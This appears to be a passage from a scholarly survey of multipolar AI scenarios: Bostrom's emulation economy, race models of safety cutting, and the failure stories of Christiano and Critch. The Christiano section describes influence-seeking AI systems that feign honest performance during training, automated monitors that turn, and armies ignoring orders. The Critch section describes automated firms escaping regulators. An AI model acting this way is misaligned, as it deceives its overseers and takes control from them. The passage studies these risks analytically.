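Bostrom also mentions a security reason for replacing workers so often. An employer could regularly return emulations in sensitive jobs to an earlier saved state, before they had time to plan a conspiracy. Where such resets also save money, competition would encourage this control measure.

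It is uncertain whether the workers would enjoy their lives. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Bostrom thought this offered little guidance, because owners could adjust a digital mind's mood directly and would choose whichever mood was most productive. The emulation economy could be close to paradise if joyful eagerness worked best, but life could be worse than in any earlier Malthusian society if anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes worked better. He therefore wanted someone to keep the ability to intervene, and the workers to have a way to end their lives if they became unbearable.

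### A rich economy in which nobody is conscious

The most extreme possibility Bostrom describes is an economy that keeps growing after the last conscious being has disappeared. In the version that begins with emulations, researchers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules built to a common standard are more productive because they work with more of the other modules, which leads more developers to adopt the standard. An emulation can then outsource its arithmetic to a specialist module, then the task of putting its thoughts into words, and eventually its personal decisions. Emulations that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, like people who grow their own vegetables, and they eventually lose out if resources flow from less efficient participants to more efficient ones.

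The economy might then consist of single modules and vast clusters of modules, with nothing organized like a human mind. People usually assume that software and multinational companies are not conscious. If these new structures weren't conscious either, the result could be what Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children," a society more intelligent and productive than today's that contained nobody who benefited.

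For this to happen, breaking minds into parts would have to be efficient, and the structures that replaced complete minds would have to lack consciousness. Bostrom accepted that breaking minds up might not be efficient. A mathematics module might work only with the language module it had developed alongside, so that complete minds remained the best workers. He also thought nobody yet knew how to judge whether the replacement structures were conscious. AI developers could reach the same result without emulations or outsourcing, by building productive systems that had never been conscious.

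### Why evolution might not favor what people value

The outsourcing scenario comes almost unchanged from Bostrom's 2004 paper, where he calls it "The Mindless Outsourcers." In a companion scenario, minds remain conscious but spend all their time on dull work, because humor, friendship, art and play no longer help anyone compete. He used the scenarios to argue against the assumption that evolution naturally leads to better things, and did not claim that either would happen.

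Evolution has produced minds, language and reason, but Bostrom pointed out that this does little to support that assumption, because observers can only look back on a history that produced observers. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, everyone able to think about the question would still live on one of the others. Past success is therefore weak evidence that success was likely, and nothing guarantees that the trend will continue.

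Evolution also produced music, dancing and jokes, which have no obvious practical use. One explanation is that such displays are hard to fake and so reveal health, status or resources, like a peacock's tail. That might keep them useful in a digital economy, but this is doubtful. Many displays evolved to attract mates, which digital minds don't need because they can reproduce by copying. Lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would have even less need for displays. Some displays are also wasteful, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great wealth to gain status.

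Hanson was more sympathetic to these possible descendants, as the blog post *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) also notes. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares people who reject such a future to parents considering disowning a child. He says that before rejecting it, they should study how the descendants live, what they enjoy and how they would criticize present-day values. Foragers looked down on farmers, and farmers on industrial workers, so an unfamiliar way of life may not be a bad one. This advice is useful for a world of hardworking emulations who find life worthwhile, but it cannot settle the case of the unconscious economy, where no one has a point of view to consider.

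In 2004 Bostrom also distinguished two ways minds with rich lives might be outcompeted. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth steadily shrank. He considered even the second outcome a disaster, because other minds would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

As a remedy, Bostrom considered taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that kept their human qualities. He doubted that markets would do enough on their own. Powerful competitors might influence lawmakers or steal, values could change over time, and each person who wanted such minds to survive could leave the expense to others. But if only one country adopted the tax, it would produce less than its rivals and eventually lose influence or repeal the policy. It might even repeal the tax early because it expected to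 fall behind. Bostrom concluded from this that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. The argument also applies to expensive AI safeguards, which a government or company might abandon in anticipation of losses.

### Why several powers might become one

In 2014, Bostrom described several ways in which a multipolar world might still produce a singleton. One is a second technological transition. Suppose two projects reach superintelligence three days apart, too close for either to dominate. If their research then runs a thousand times faster than human research, a three-day lead equals more than eight years of human research. A further breakthrough, for instance from emulations to self-improving AI, could then give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. The leader might also be more willing to attack, since digital minds can restore themselves from backups after a counterattack.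 But if the spread of discoveries between rivals sped up as much as research did, a small lead would still give little advantage.

Later in the book, Bostrom considers how a careful leader could use the time between the two transitions. If its emulations ran 100,000 times faster than human brains, a six-month lead would give them 50,000 subjective years to work on controlling AI before other emulations caught up. They would not have this time in a close race, so Bostrom warns that rivalry among emulation projects could reduce the chance of solving the control problem before the second transition.

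Organizations might also grow much larger than they can today, because members who shared a final goal would need less supervision and lose less effort to office politics. Shulman's superorganisms are the clearest example, but Bostrom thought the argument applied to any digital agents whose makers could give them the same final goal. Copying a selfish agent would not be enough, because each copy would care about itself. A state could staff its police and army with agents that shared a goal, which would strengthen either a democracy or a dictatorship.

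Finally, rival powers might unite by treaty. They would have much to gain, including fewer wars and enough time to examine new AI designs before anyone used them, but they would need to know that nobody was cheating. A nuclear program leaves physical evidence, while digital minds could design a weapon or a new AI and leave little for an inspector to find. Reliable lie detection would help, unless a leader secretly ordered a violation and then erased the memory of doing so. Bostrom suggested that states could agree to test their officials regularly, ideally before anyone could prepare such a deception.

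Detecting a treaty violation is not enough if the violator gains so much that it no longer cares how others respond. The parties could create an independent agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any of them. To protect vital security interests, the agency would have to be more powerful than its members, which would make it a singleton. The parties might be superintelligent by then, and so better able to design an agency they could trust.

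The parties would still have to agree on how to divide the gains. An AI that could bind itself irrevocably might announce that it would reject any deal giving it less than 99%, leaving the other side to choose between 1% and nothing. The other side could protect itself by first committing to refuse unfair offers. If both made incompatible commitments, they might end up at war. Bostrom hoped that a shared idea of fairness would help them agree, but accepted that the conflict might never end.

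### Keeping control measures among rivals

In Chapter 11, Bostrom mainly describes the world after several superintelligent systems have arrived, and leaves the race to build them for a later chapter. He says almost nothing about how a developer could keep a box, a tripwire or a slow release schedule while competitors used no such measures. When he discusses obedient digital workers, he assumes that developers have already perfected methods of choosing a machine's goals. He adds that a new machine might be easier to control if it joins a stable society of law-abiding superintelligences, but does not explain how the earlier ones became law-abiding.

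Bostrom's argument that emulations that refuse to outsource would lose out to competitors also applies to a developer that keeps its system boxed. Customers would still pay for reliability and obedience, but would have little reason to pay for a restriction that mainly protected other people. Competition might therefore produce machines that faithfully serve their owners, while the owners' combined choices leave everyone worse off.

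The treaty discussion comes closest to a remedy. But superintelligent powers would negotiate such a treaty too late for any control measure that had to work during their creation. Bostrom ends the chapter by returning to the problem of controlling a single system, because dividing power among several leaves that problem unsolved and adds coordination failures.

### Which assumptions each conclusion needs

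The chapter's conclusions do not stand or fall together:

| Conclusion | Does it need emulations? | What must law and property be like? | Does it need selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wages fall below subsistence | No, any cheap and complete substitute is enough | No effective limits on machine labor | No |
| People who own capital become rich | No | Secure property over a long period | No, and selection for large families could reverse it |
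| Everyone ends up at subsistence | No, though copying makes it faster | Free reproduction, with a common pool or weak property rights | Yes, unless most already want many offspring |
| Employers routinely delete conscious workers | Needs emulations or other conscious AI | Deletion is legal or workers consent | Only for workers to accept it willingly |
| Nobody is conscious | No | Efficient participants gain at the expense of others | Yes |
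| A second transition creates a singleton | Needs emulations or another intermediate stage | Little dependence | No |

If human owners can keep their wealth indefinitely, they can keep paying for music, friendship and inefficient minds, and so could emulations with savings. Such minds would die out only if something took their resources, or if they spent them, failed to pass on their values, or lost a contest for new resources that nobody yet owns. Bostrom's forecasts of human wealth and of a world without consciousness are therefore unlikely to come true in the same period, though both could happen if property rights held at first and broke down later.

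The argument from selection requires that minds vary in how they behave, that they can pass those differences on, and that the qualities people value put them at a competitive disadvantage. AI systems could meet the first two conditions as easily as emulations could. Bostrom left open the empirical question of whether they would meet the third.

### Bostrom's later proposals

More recently, Bostrom has proposed arrangements that allow several developers. In his 2025 paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he suggests that one or more companies develop human-level AI within a framework set by government, while people around the world can buy their shares. This would spread ownership of capital more widely before wages fell, although people with nothing to invest would still need help. He considers this model more practical than a single international project, especially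 if human-level AI arrives soon.

Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people alive today, who would die of aging and disease without superintelligence. Under many of its assumptions, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom had already recognized in the 2014 book that living people had more reason to hurry than future generations did. But a developer with close rivals could risk even that brief pause only if the rivals paused too.

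## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race model: why rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical version of Bostrom's warning that close rivals may skimp on safeguards. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They often cut safety even though they estimate the danger correctly and a disaster would leave them with nothing. The model gives formulas for how much they cut safety.

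### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, but as e rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad for it as a disaster.

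The value of μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that goes from total safety to none adds 1 to its score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, a reckless team can overtake only rivals that are slightly better. If μ is close to 0, capability hardly matters, and the only stable outcome is that no team takes any precautions.

In the model, a team without rivals would choose total safety because it would win at any speed, so all the risk comes from competition. This makes the mechanism easy to study, but it also means we cannot use the model to determine whether competition is why real developers cut safety.

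### When nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, since organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

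Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one team considers cutting its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and letting a rival win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is ε × es/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

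s = μ/(en)

with a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%.

Suppose two teams both start at total safety. Each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to about 0.82, it wins two races out of three and its expected payoff rises to 0.54, while the careful team's falls to 0.33. The careful team then has a reason to cut too. They reach a point where neither can gain from a further cut when both are at a safety of 0.5, and each then has an expected payoff of only 0.25. Both would prefer to return to total safety, but neither would stay there without some assurance about the other.

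Lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk, because the formula for two teams then gives s = 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1. At 0.5, each team gets half the benefit of a rival's success, so it has less to gain from winning and more to lose from a disaster.

### What teams know about each other

With private information, each team knows only its own capability, x. With public information, every team knows all capabilities, and the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the top two. The most capable team wins in both cases, but how careful it is depends on what the teams know.

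| Information | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster when μ is small | Risk of disaster when μ is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Private | x/k, where k = en − e + 1 | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k), if μ < k | k^n/((n + 1)μ^n) |
| Public | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) |

These formulas give the following risks:

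| Teams (n) | μ | Enmity (e) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

The risk of disaster is never higher when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, than when they know their own or everyone's. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, a fully safe team without this information could cut its safety by 0.1 and win 5 percentage points more often. But it would also add a 10-percentage-point risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain, so it has no reason to cut.

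Now suppose the team learns that its capability is 0.5. It would win only a quarter of the time against an equally careful rival, so the same cut loses it 2.5 points instead of 5, which makes cutting worthwhile. Once weak teams cut safety, scores bunch together, each further cut moves a team past more rivals, and stronger teams start cutting too.

With public information, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower could win by choosing a level slightly below 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were more careful, the follower would gain by overtaking, so this threat limits how careful the leader can be, even though the follower never wins.

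At lower enmity, public information can be safer than private information. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, a leader that can see a gap of 0.5 or more is completely safe. A team that knows only its own capability would need a capability of 1.5 to be that safe, which no team has. The risk is therefore 42% with public information and 56% with private.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when information is private and capability matters a lot. With μ = 10 and e = 1, each of two teams takes risks only if its capability is below 2, and both are below 2 in 4% of races. With five teams, the threshold rises to 5, but all five are below it in only about 3% of races, and the most capable of them is probably not far below 5 and so fairly careful. With public information, going from two teams to five more than doubles the risk, because a close second place becomes more likely.

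Armstrong and colleagues suggested favoring technical approaches in which taking risks adds little speed, and reducing enmity through trust, shared discoveries or joint projects. They also suggested that teams might keep their capabilities secret when enmity is high, but noted that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, whereas real research involves a lot of luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the trailing side a chance of winning. It models two states building a dangerous military technology and adds a parameter m, called decisiveness. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)). A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 5 and 73% if m is 10. If m is 0, each state has a 50% chance, and as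 m grows the result approaches the 2013 model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. When states learn each other's capabilities, some find that they are too far apart to bother competing, while others find that they are nearly level and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In one of their examples, public information becomes the riskier of the two at a decisiveness of m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. The earlier warning about information therefore applies mainly to races in which the remaining steps are clear and small leads matter.

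Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that races become more decisive as research matures. For example, physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. American scientists began to conceal their results around 1940, as success looked more likely.

The historical examples only loosely support the theory. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had 4. False beliefs about a rival clearly fed that race, but the danger was a larger arsenal, not carelessly built missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues also mention Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Fear of a rival may therefore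 explain why a project starts but not why it continues to take such risks.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the 2013 model, the risk of disaster depends only on how careful the winner was. That would make sense if the first powerful AI determined the outcome for everyone. But if several developers run risky systems, or test them during the race, each developer's precautions affect the risk.

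Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. The greater the loser's weight, the less careful both sides become. By their formula, if luck plays no part, two states with no information, μ = 2 and e = 1 choose complete safety when only the winner's precautions count, but a safety level of 0.5 when both sides' precautions count equally, which raises the risk from zero to 50%. Each state's precautions still slow it down, but half of their effect now goes to making the rival's victory safer.

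When many comparable AI systems exist, each developer benefits less from its own control measures but gives up just as much to use them. A state also becomes less careful when a disaster would matter less to its rival than to itself.

Extra developers may have a similar effect in an industry that shares a limited supply of researchers and computing power. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of its resources toward speed.

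### Developers who can slow down or stop

The teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other, whereas real AI developers can watch their competitors and change course every month. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

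*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until either chooses to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the frontier cannot pass a certain ceiling, because a firm deciding whether to stop there knows its rival would stop too. The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The gap between the two limits how much an active rival can add to the danger. In one example, firms choose how much to produce, and better technology lowers their costs. The floor is at 0.51 units of development time and the ceiling at 0.59, so nearly all the advance would happen without a close rival. In another, firms compete for shares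 of a prize, and Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give a floor of about 1.9 and a ceiling of about 3.5. Competition adds much more danger when profits depend heavily on being ahead.

These results change if firms find out late that a rival has stopped. With a long enough delay, both may race forever, which would make a disaster certain. Quick detection makes an endless race less likely but tempts each firm to let the other stop first. When each firm also has some doubt that the other is rational, a moderate improvement in detection can make an early stop harder to sustain, and only a larger improvement makes it stable again.

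In Armstrong and colleagues' model, "information" means what teams know about each other's abilities before they choose how careful to be, while in *Racing to Ruin* it means whether a firm can see its rival stop. A developer might keep its abilities secret and still let inspectors confirm that it has halted a project, which would avoid some of the danger in both models.

That compromise is harder when firms only want to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can vary their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology moves ahead of safety. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, each can build a larger lead before its rival notices, so holding back is harder to sustain.

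In this model, the outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or stay in step with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is more likely when safety research moves faster and when firms are more patient.

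A numerical example shows when competition is to blame. Suppose two firms start level, and their profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research. Even if they could sign a binding agreement, they would prefer to race if the yearly risk of disaster, once they were ahead of safety research, stayed below 5%. The public might find even a 1% yearly risk intolerable, but the firms in this model count only their own lost profits. Below 5%, then, they race because neither cares about other people's losses, and an agreement between them would not fix that. If they race at a higher risk, they are doing something neither wants, which fits the idea of a harmful race much better.

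### People and language models in the race

Domingos and Han tested a simplified race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In each round, two players secretly chose Safe or Unsafe development. As *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) explains, Unsafe always paid more within a round. But every Unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback at the end. Only the winner, or both players if they tied, faced that risk.

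Players responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often. A small set of conditional strategies reproduced this pattern, which attitudes to risk alone could not explain. This is the best evidence here that competition itself makes people less careful, because the experiment controlled the rules of the race. The result agrees with the private-information case of the 2013 model, in which weak teams cut safety the most.

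However, the setback in the game hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone, and the players were not running companies with regulators, staff and customers. *Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the game with language models and extended it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme policies than people did, so they may be poor substitutes for human decision-makers.

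### How much it hurts to come second

Much depends on enmity, which the 2013 model caps at 1. A government that considered a rival's victory worse than a shared disaster would have an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues mentioned but left out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if governments see coming second as infinitely bad, they will rationally remove safeguards to go faster. It challenges the common belief that a big enough potential disaster would deter everyone from racing.

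Other work reaches more hopeful conclusions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The winner's advantage ranges from nothing to everything, and the paper argues that self-interest could lead countries toward a moratorium. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing, like defecting in the standard prisoner's dilemma, is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

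In the 2013 model, when teams do not know their capabilities, total safety is the equilibrium even without an agreement if enmity is low enough or skill matters enough, so the model is not a strict prisoner's dilemma either. Falling behind also does not always make a country reckless. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a lagging country in a moderately hostile race does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that when enmity is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous.

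These papers disagree mainly about how bad it would be to lose, which nobody can measure in advance. Leaders who describe AI as a contest that only one country can survive may increase the danger by raising enmity, even if they are wrong.

### Customers, courts and regulators

In the 2013 model, precautions always slow a team down and bring it no benefit except a lower risk of disaster. Most companies have other reasons to make safe products, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list several in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Customers may refuse to buy a product they consider dangerous, or pay less for it. An accident can damage a company's reputation and lead to lawsuits or stricter rules. Employees and managers may also care about the people their products affect. To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, but they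 warn that treating companies this way can make the assumption come true.

They still think these incentives are probably weaker for AI than for most other products. Customers can avoid a dangerous system only if they can tell it is dangerous, and even experts struggle to explain why a neural network made a particular decision. Some harm also falls on people who never bought the product. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver, and the maker will spend too little on preventing such accidents unless the law makes it pay for them.

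Even a company without competitors would have too little reason to prevent harm to outsiders, but competition can make this problem worse by adding a penalty for delay. Askell and colleagues expect that penalty to be large only if being first brings a lasting advantage, which is uncertain. A company that arrives later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and will know more about customers and future regulation. If this lets it catch up easily, it loses little by being careful.

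AI development may also be a continuing race with no finishing line. Companies in such a race still have a reason to hurry, particularly when the gap between them is small, but expecting to need the goodwill of customers and regulators for many years gives them a reason for caution. The 2013 model leaves this out because its race ends with a single winner.

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety:

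- They trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- They lose little if others break their word.
- They gain little by breaking their own.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Some of these conditions correspond to parameters in the race model. Companies that benefit from each other's success have low enmity, and a developer gains little by secretly cutting safety when μ is high. The formulas don't include trust, because each team chooses what is best for itself. Trust becomes essential once developers can make promises and check whether others keep them.

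### Why aviation is careful

Some competitive industries maintain or even raise their safety standards. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, describes Will Hunt's 2020 study of how aviation companies were adopting AI. Hunt found a gentle race to the top, in which companies invested in testing unprompted and introduced AI carefully. Even developers of military avionics were cautious, although rivalry between states is the usual example of a race that rewards recklessness.

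Higgins writes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, but that the risk of dying on a US airline over the past five years was almost zero. He credits shared safety data and cooperation among companies that compete for the same passengers.

Hunt's study is good evidence that competition does not always weaken safety, but it cannot show that competition improved safety. Aviation regulators can keep an aircraft on the ground until it passes their tests, so a manufacturer that skips them may not reach the market any sooner. In the race model's terms, regulation removes most of the score a team could gain by cutting safety. In a 2020 article for Fortune, Hunt attributed the slow adoption of AI partly to regulation, writing that companies had no assurance that an AI product would meet future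 rules and that suitable standards could take years or even decades to develop.

Crashes are also visible, and investigators can usually find out who was at fault. Passengers and crew are among the victims, so airlines lose business when flying seems dangerous. The industry learned much of what it knows from earlier accidents. AI developers could learn the same way from common, limited failures, but not from one that nobody survives or can reverse.

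Even when AI accidents are visible, companies do not automatically learn from each other's failures. Bauranov (2026), in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, points out that the whole aviation industry learns from a plane crash, whereas American regulators treat a driverless-car company's failures as that company's problem alone. As a result, the same accidents keep happening. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in the last school year.

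### Which AI safeguards the market rewards

Anthropic has argued that AI companies can race to the top, with a leading developer making safety a selling point that others have to match. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that this works for some problems. Customers complain when a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, and one chief executive promised on a Sunday to fix such faults as soon as possible. Once one company finds a solution, its rivals come under pressure to find one too.

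The aviation comparison fits this kind of fault well. A business that uses AI to write software will notice when the system ignores instructions or falsely reports that a task is finished, and it can switch to a competitor. Competition may also encourage security measures that protect customers' own data.

Customers have less reason to pay for boxing, tripwires and slow deployment, which often protect other people from something nobody has yet experienced. A developer that delays a model to study a rare danger may have no visible benefit to show its customers. The threat of a lawsuit might not do much to encourage these measures either, because a company cannot pay for damage far greater than its assets. The race model is the better guide for these measures, provided that rivals are close, being first is valuable and no regulator makes everyone wait.

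Developers' caution also depends on how they expect the race to end. A company that expects to sell AI for decades has a reputation to protect, but one that expects the next breakthrough to decide everything has little reason to protect its reputation and may ignore incentives that would otherwise have made it careful.

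## Christiano's and Critch's stories of competing automated firms

The race model ends when one team builds a powerful AI. Two essays by AI researchers describe what might happen if many companies and governments ran such systems and none took over at the start. In both, people lose control gradually, during an economic boom, and mostly through decisions that seem sensible at the time.

### Getting what you can measure

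*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try hundreds of messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the advice helped. Similarly, a police force can easily count reported crimes but not the crimes it prevented.

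Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it searches through huge numbers of possible actions for the ones that score well. Companies and governments would give AI systems measurable substitutes for what people want, such as profit or the number of complaints. At first, a better score would usually mean that people were better off. Later, the easiest ways to improve the score would no longer help them. A company can raise its profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and a police force can reduce complaints by suppressing them.

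In Christiano's story, people notice some of these failures and respond with better measures and new rules. This works until the economy becomes too complicated for anyone to follow. People then hand the correction of AI systems over to other AI systems, which need a measurable goal of their own. Eventually, any large reform would lower the scores of millions of systems, so they would oppose it. Some countries might slow down anyway, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano doubted that everyone would ever agree at one moment that something had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while.

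Even a world government with no rivals would have this problem if it judged its police by the number of complaints. But competition makes the problem harder to correct, because a country that returned to slower human judgment would fall behind the others. Competition also makes some measures hard to replace. A company could judge its AI by how well its customers' lives go, but it would still need enough profit to stay in business.

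### Systems that seek influence

The second half of Christiano's essay describes a more sudden failure. Training tries out many ways of thinking and keeps those that perform well. If it produces a system that seeks influence for its own sake and understands its situation, that system would perform well too, because good results are a way to gain influence. Its score would look the same as that of a system that was only trying to do its job.

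Christiano did not know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what its makers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to gain anything by seeking influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time, even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

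Careless testing could make the problem worse, because developers who give more responsibility to systems that seem honest are rewarding them for seeming honest. People can catch an influence-seeking system only while they understand something it does not. Once they automate the monitoring, the monitors might start to seek influence as well.

At first, influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful and look harmless. Their incentives would change once society relied so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures in which these systems stopped cooperating. The failure could also be quiet. Generals might give an order and find that an automated army ignored it. By that time, reducing society's dependence on machines might be very expensive. Christiano feared that people would not pay for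 such precautions without a clear warning. If they were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

Because the selection happens during training, this failure does not require competition between companies either. Christiano thought that with fast enough progress, the same problems would arise inside a single laboratory. A world with many automated organizations would mainly give influence-seeking systems more places to establish themselves.

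### The production web

Competition has a much larger part in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). Its main story goes as follows:

1. Several technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling conflicts among their staff.
2. Companies that keep human managers begin to fall behind, so almost every industry automates management, in some cases up to the chief executive.
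3. The most automated companies negotiate faster and begin to trade mainly with one another. Between them, firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can supply everything the group needs. Critch calls this group the production web. One of its members develops software that can do engineering work, including improvements to the management software, and within a few years machines replace nearly all the human workers, who receive generous payments.
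4. Banks run by humans are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records that would have shown them what the companies were doing.
5. The companies sell people an abundance of very cheap goods. Even their own directors can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just keeping it content. Competition law is little help, because it looks for harm to consumers and consumers are getting bargains.
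6. People finally agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

In another version, the banks automate too, and regulators demand more detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either do the same or become less important. Some people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but that would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

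### Why it doesn't matter who automates first

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to reach the same result no matter which participants carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up, so the process is robust. Different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up, so it is also agent-agnostic. If you wanted to keep just one person away from the restaurant, it might be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else.

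Critch retold the production web story with engineers automating their work before managers automate theirs. The coding software helps companies build automated negotiators and later automated managers, and the ending is the same. Whichever job people still do becomes the slowest part of the business, so the next company can gain an advantage by automating it. The ending is also the same whether automated companies abandon human banks or the banks automate themselves.

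A company that adopts a control measure alone falls behind its competitors and has to drop the measure to catch up. Critch therefore recommends easing the pressure to produce and finding ways for companies to cooperate more, as well as giving each AI system a strong preference for keeping humans alive and in charge.

Another of his stories shows how competition can make a control measure useless without anyone removing it. Two countries build systems to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people read the warnings first but have orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. A malfunction kills everyone in both versions. A human check might do more good than it does in this story. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false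 alarm.

The production web stories explain clearly what a robust process is, but they are weak evidence that the real economy is one. Critch wrote every version with the same competitive pressure and the same ending. One reader objected that the stories assume a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient method. Real companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers sometimes reject automation.

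### Would a loyal AI let its owners die?

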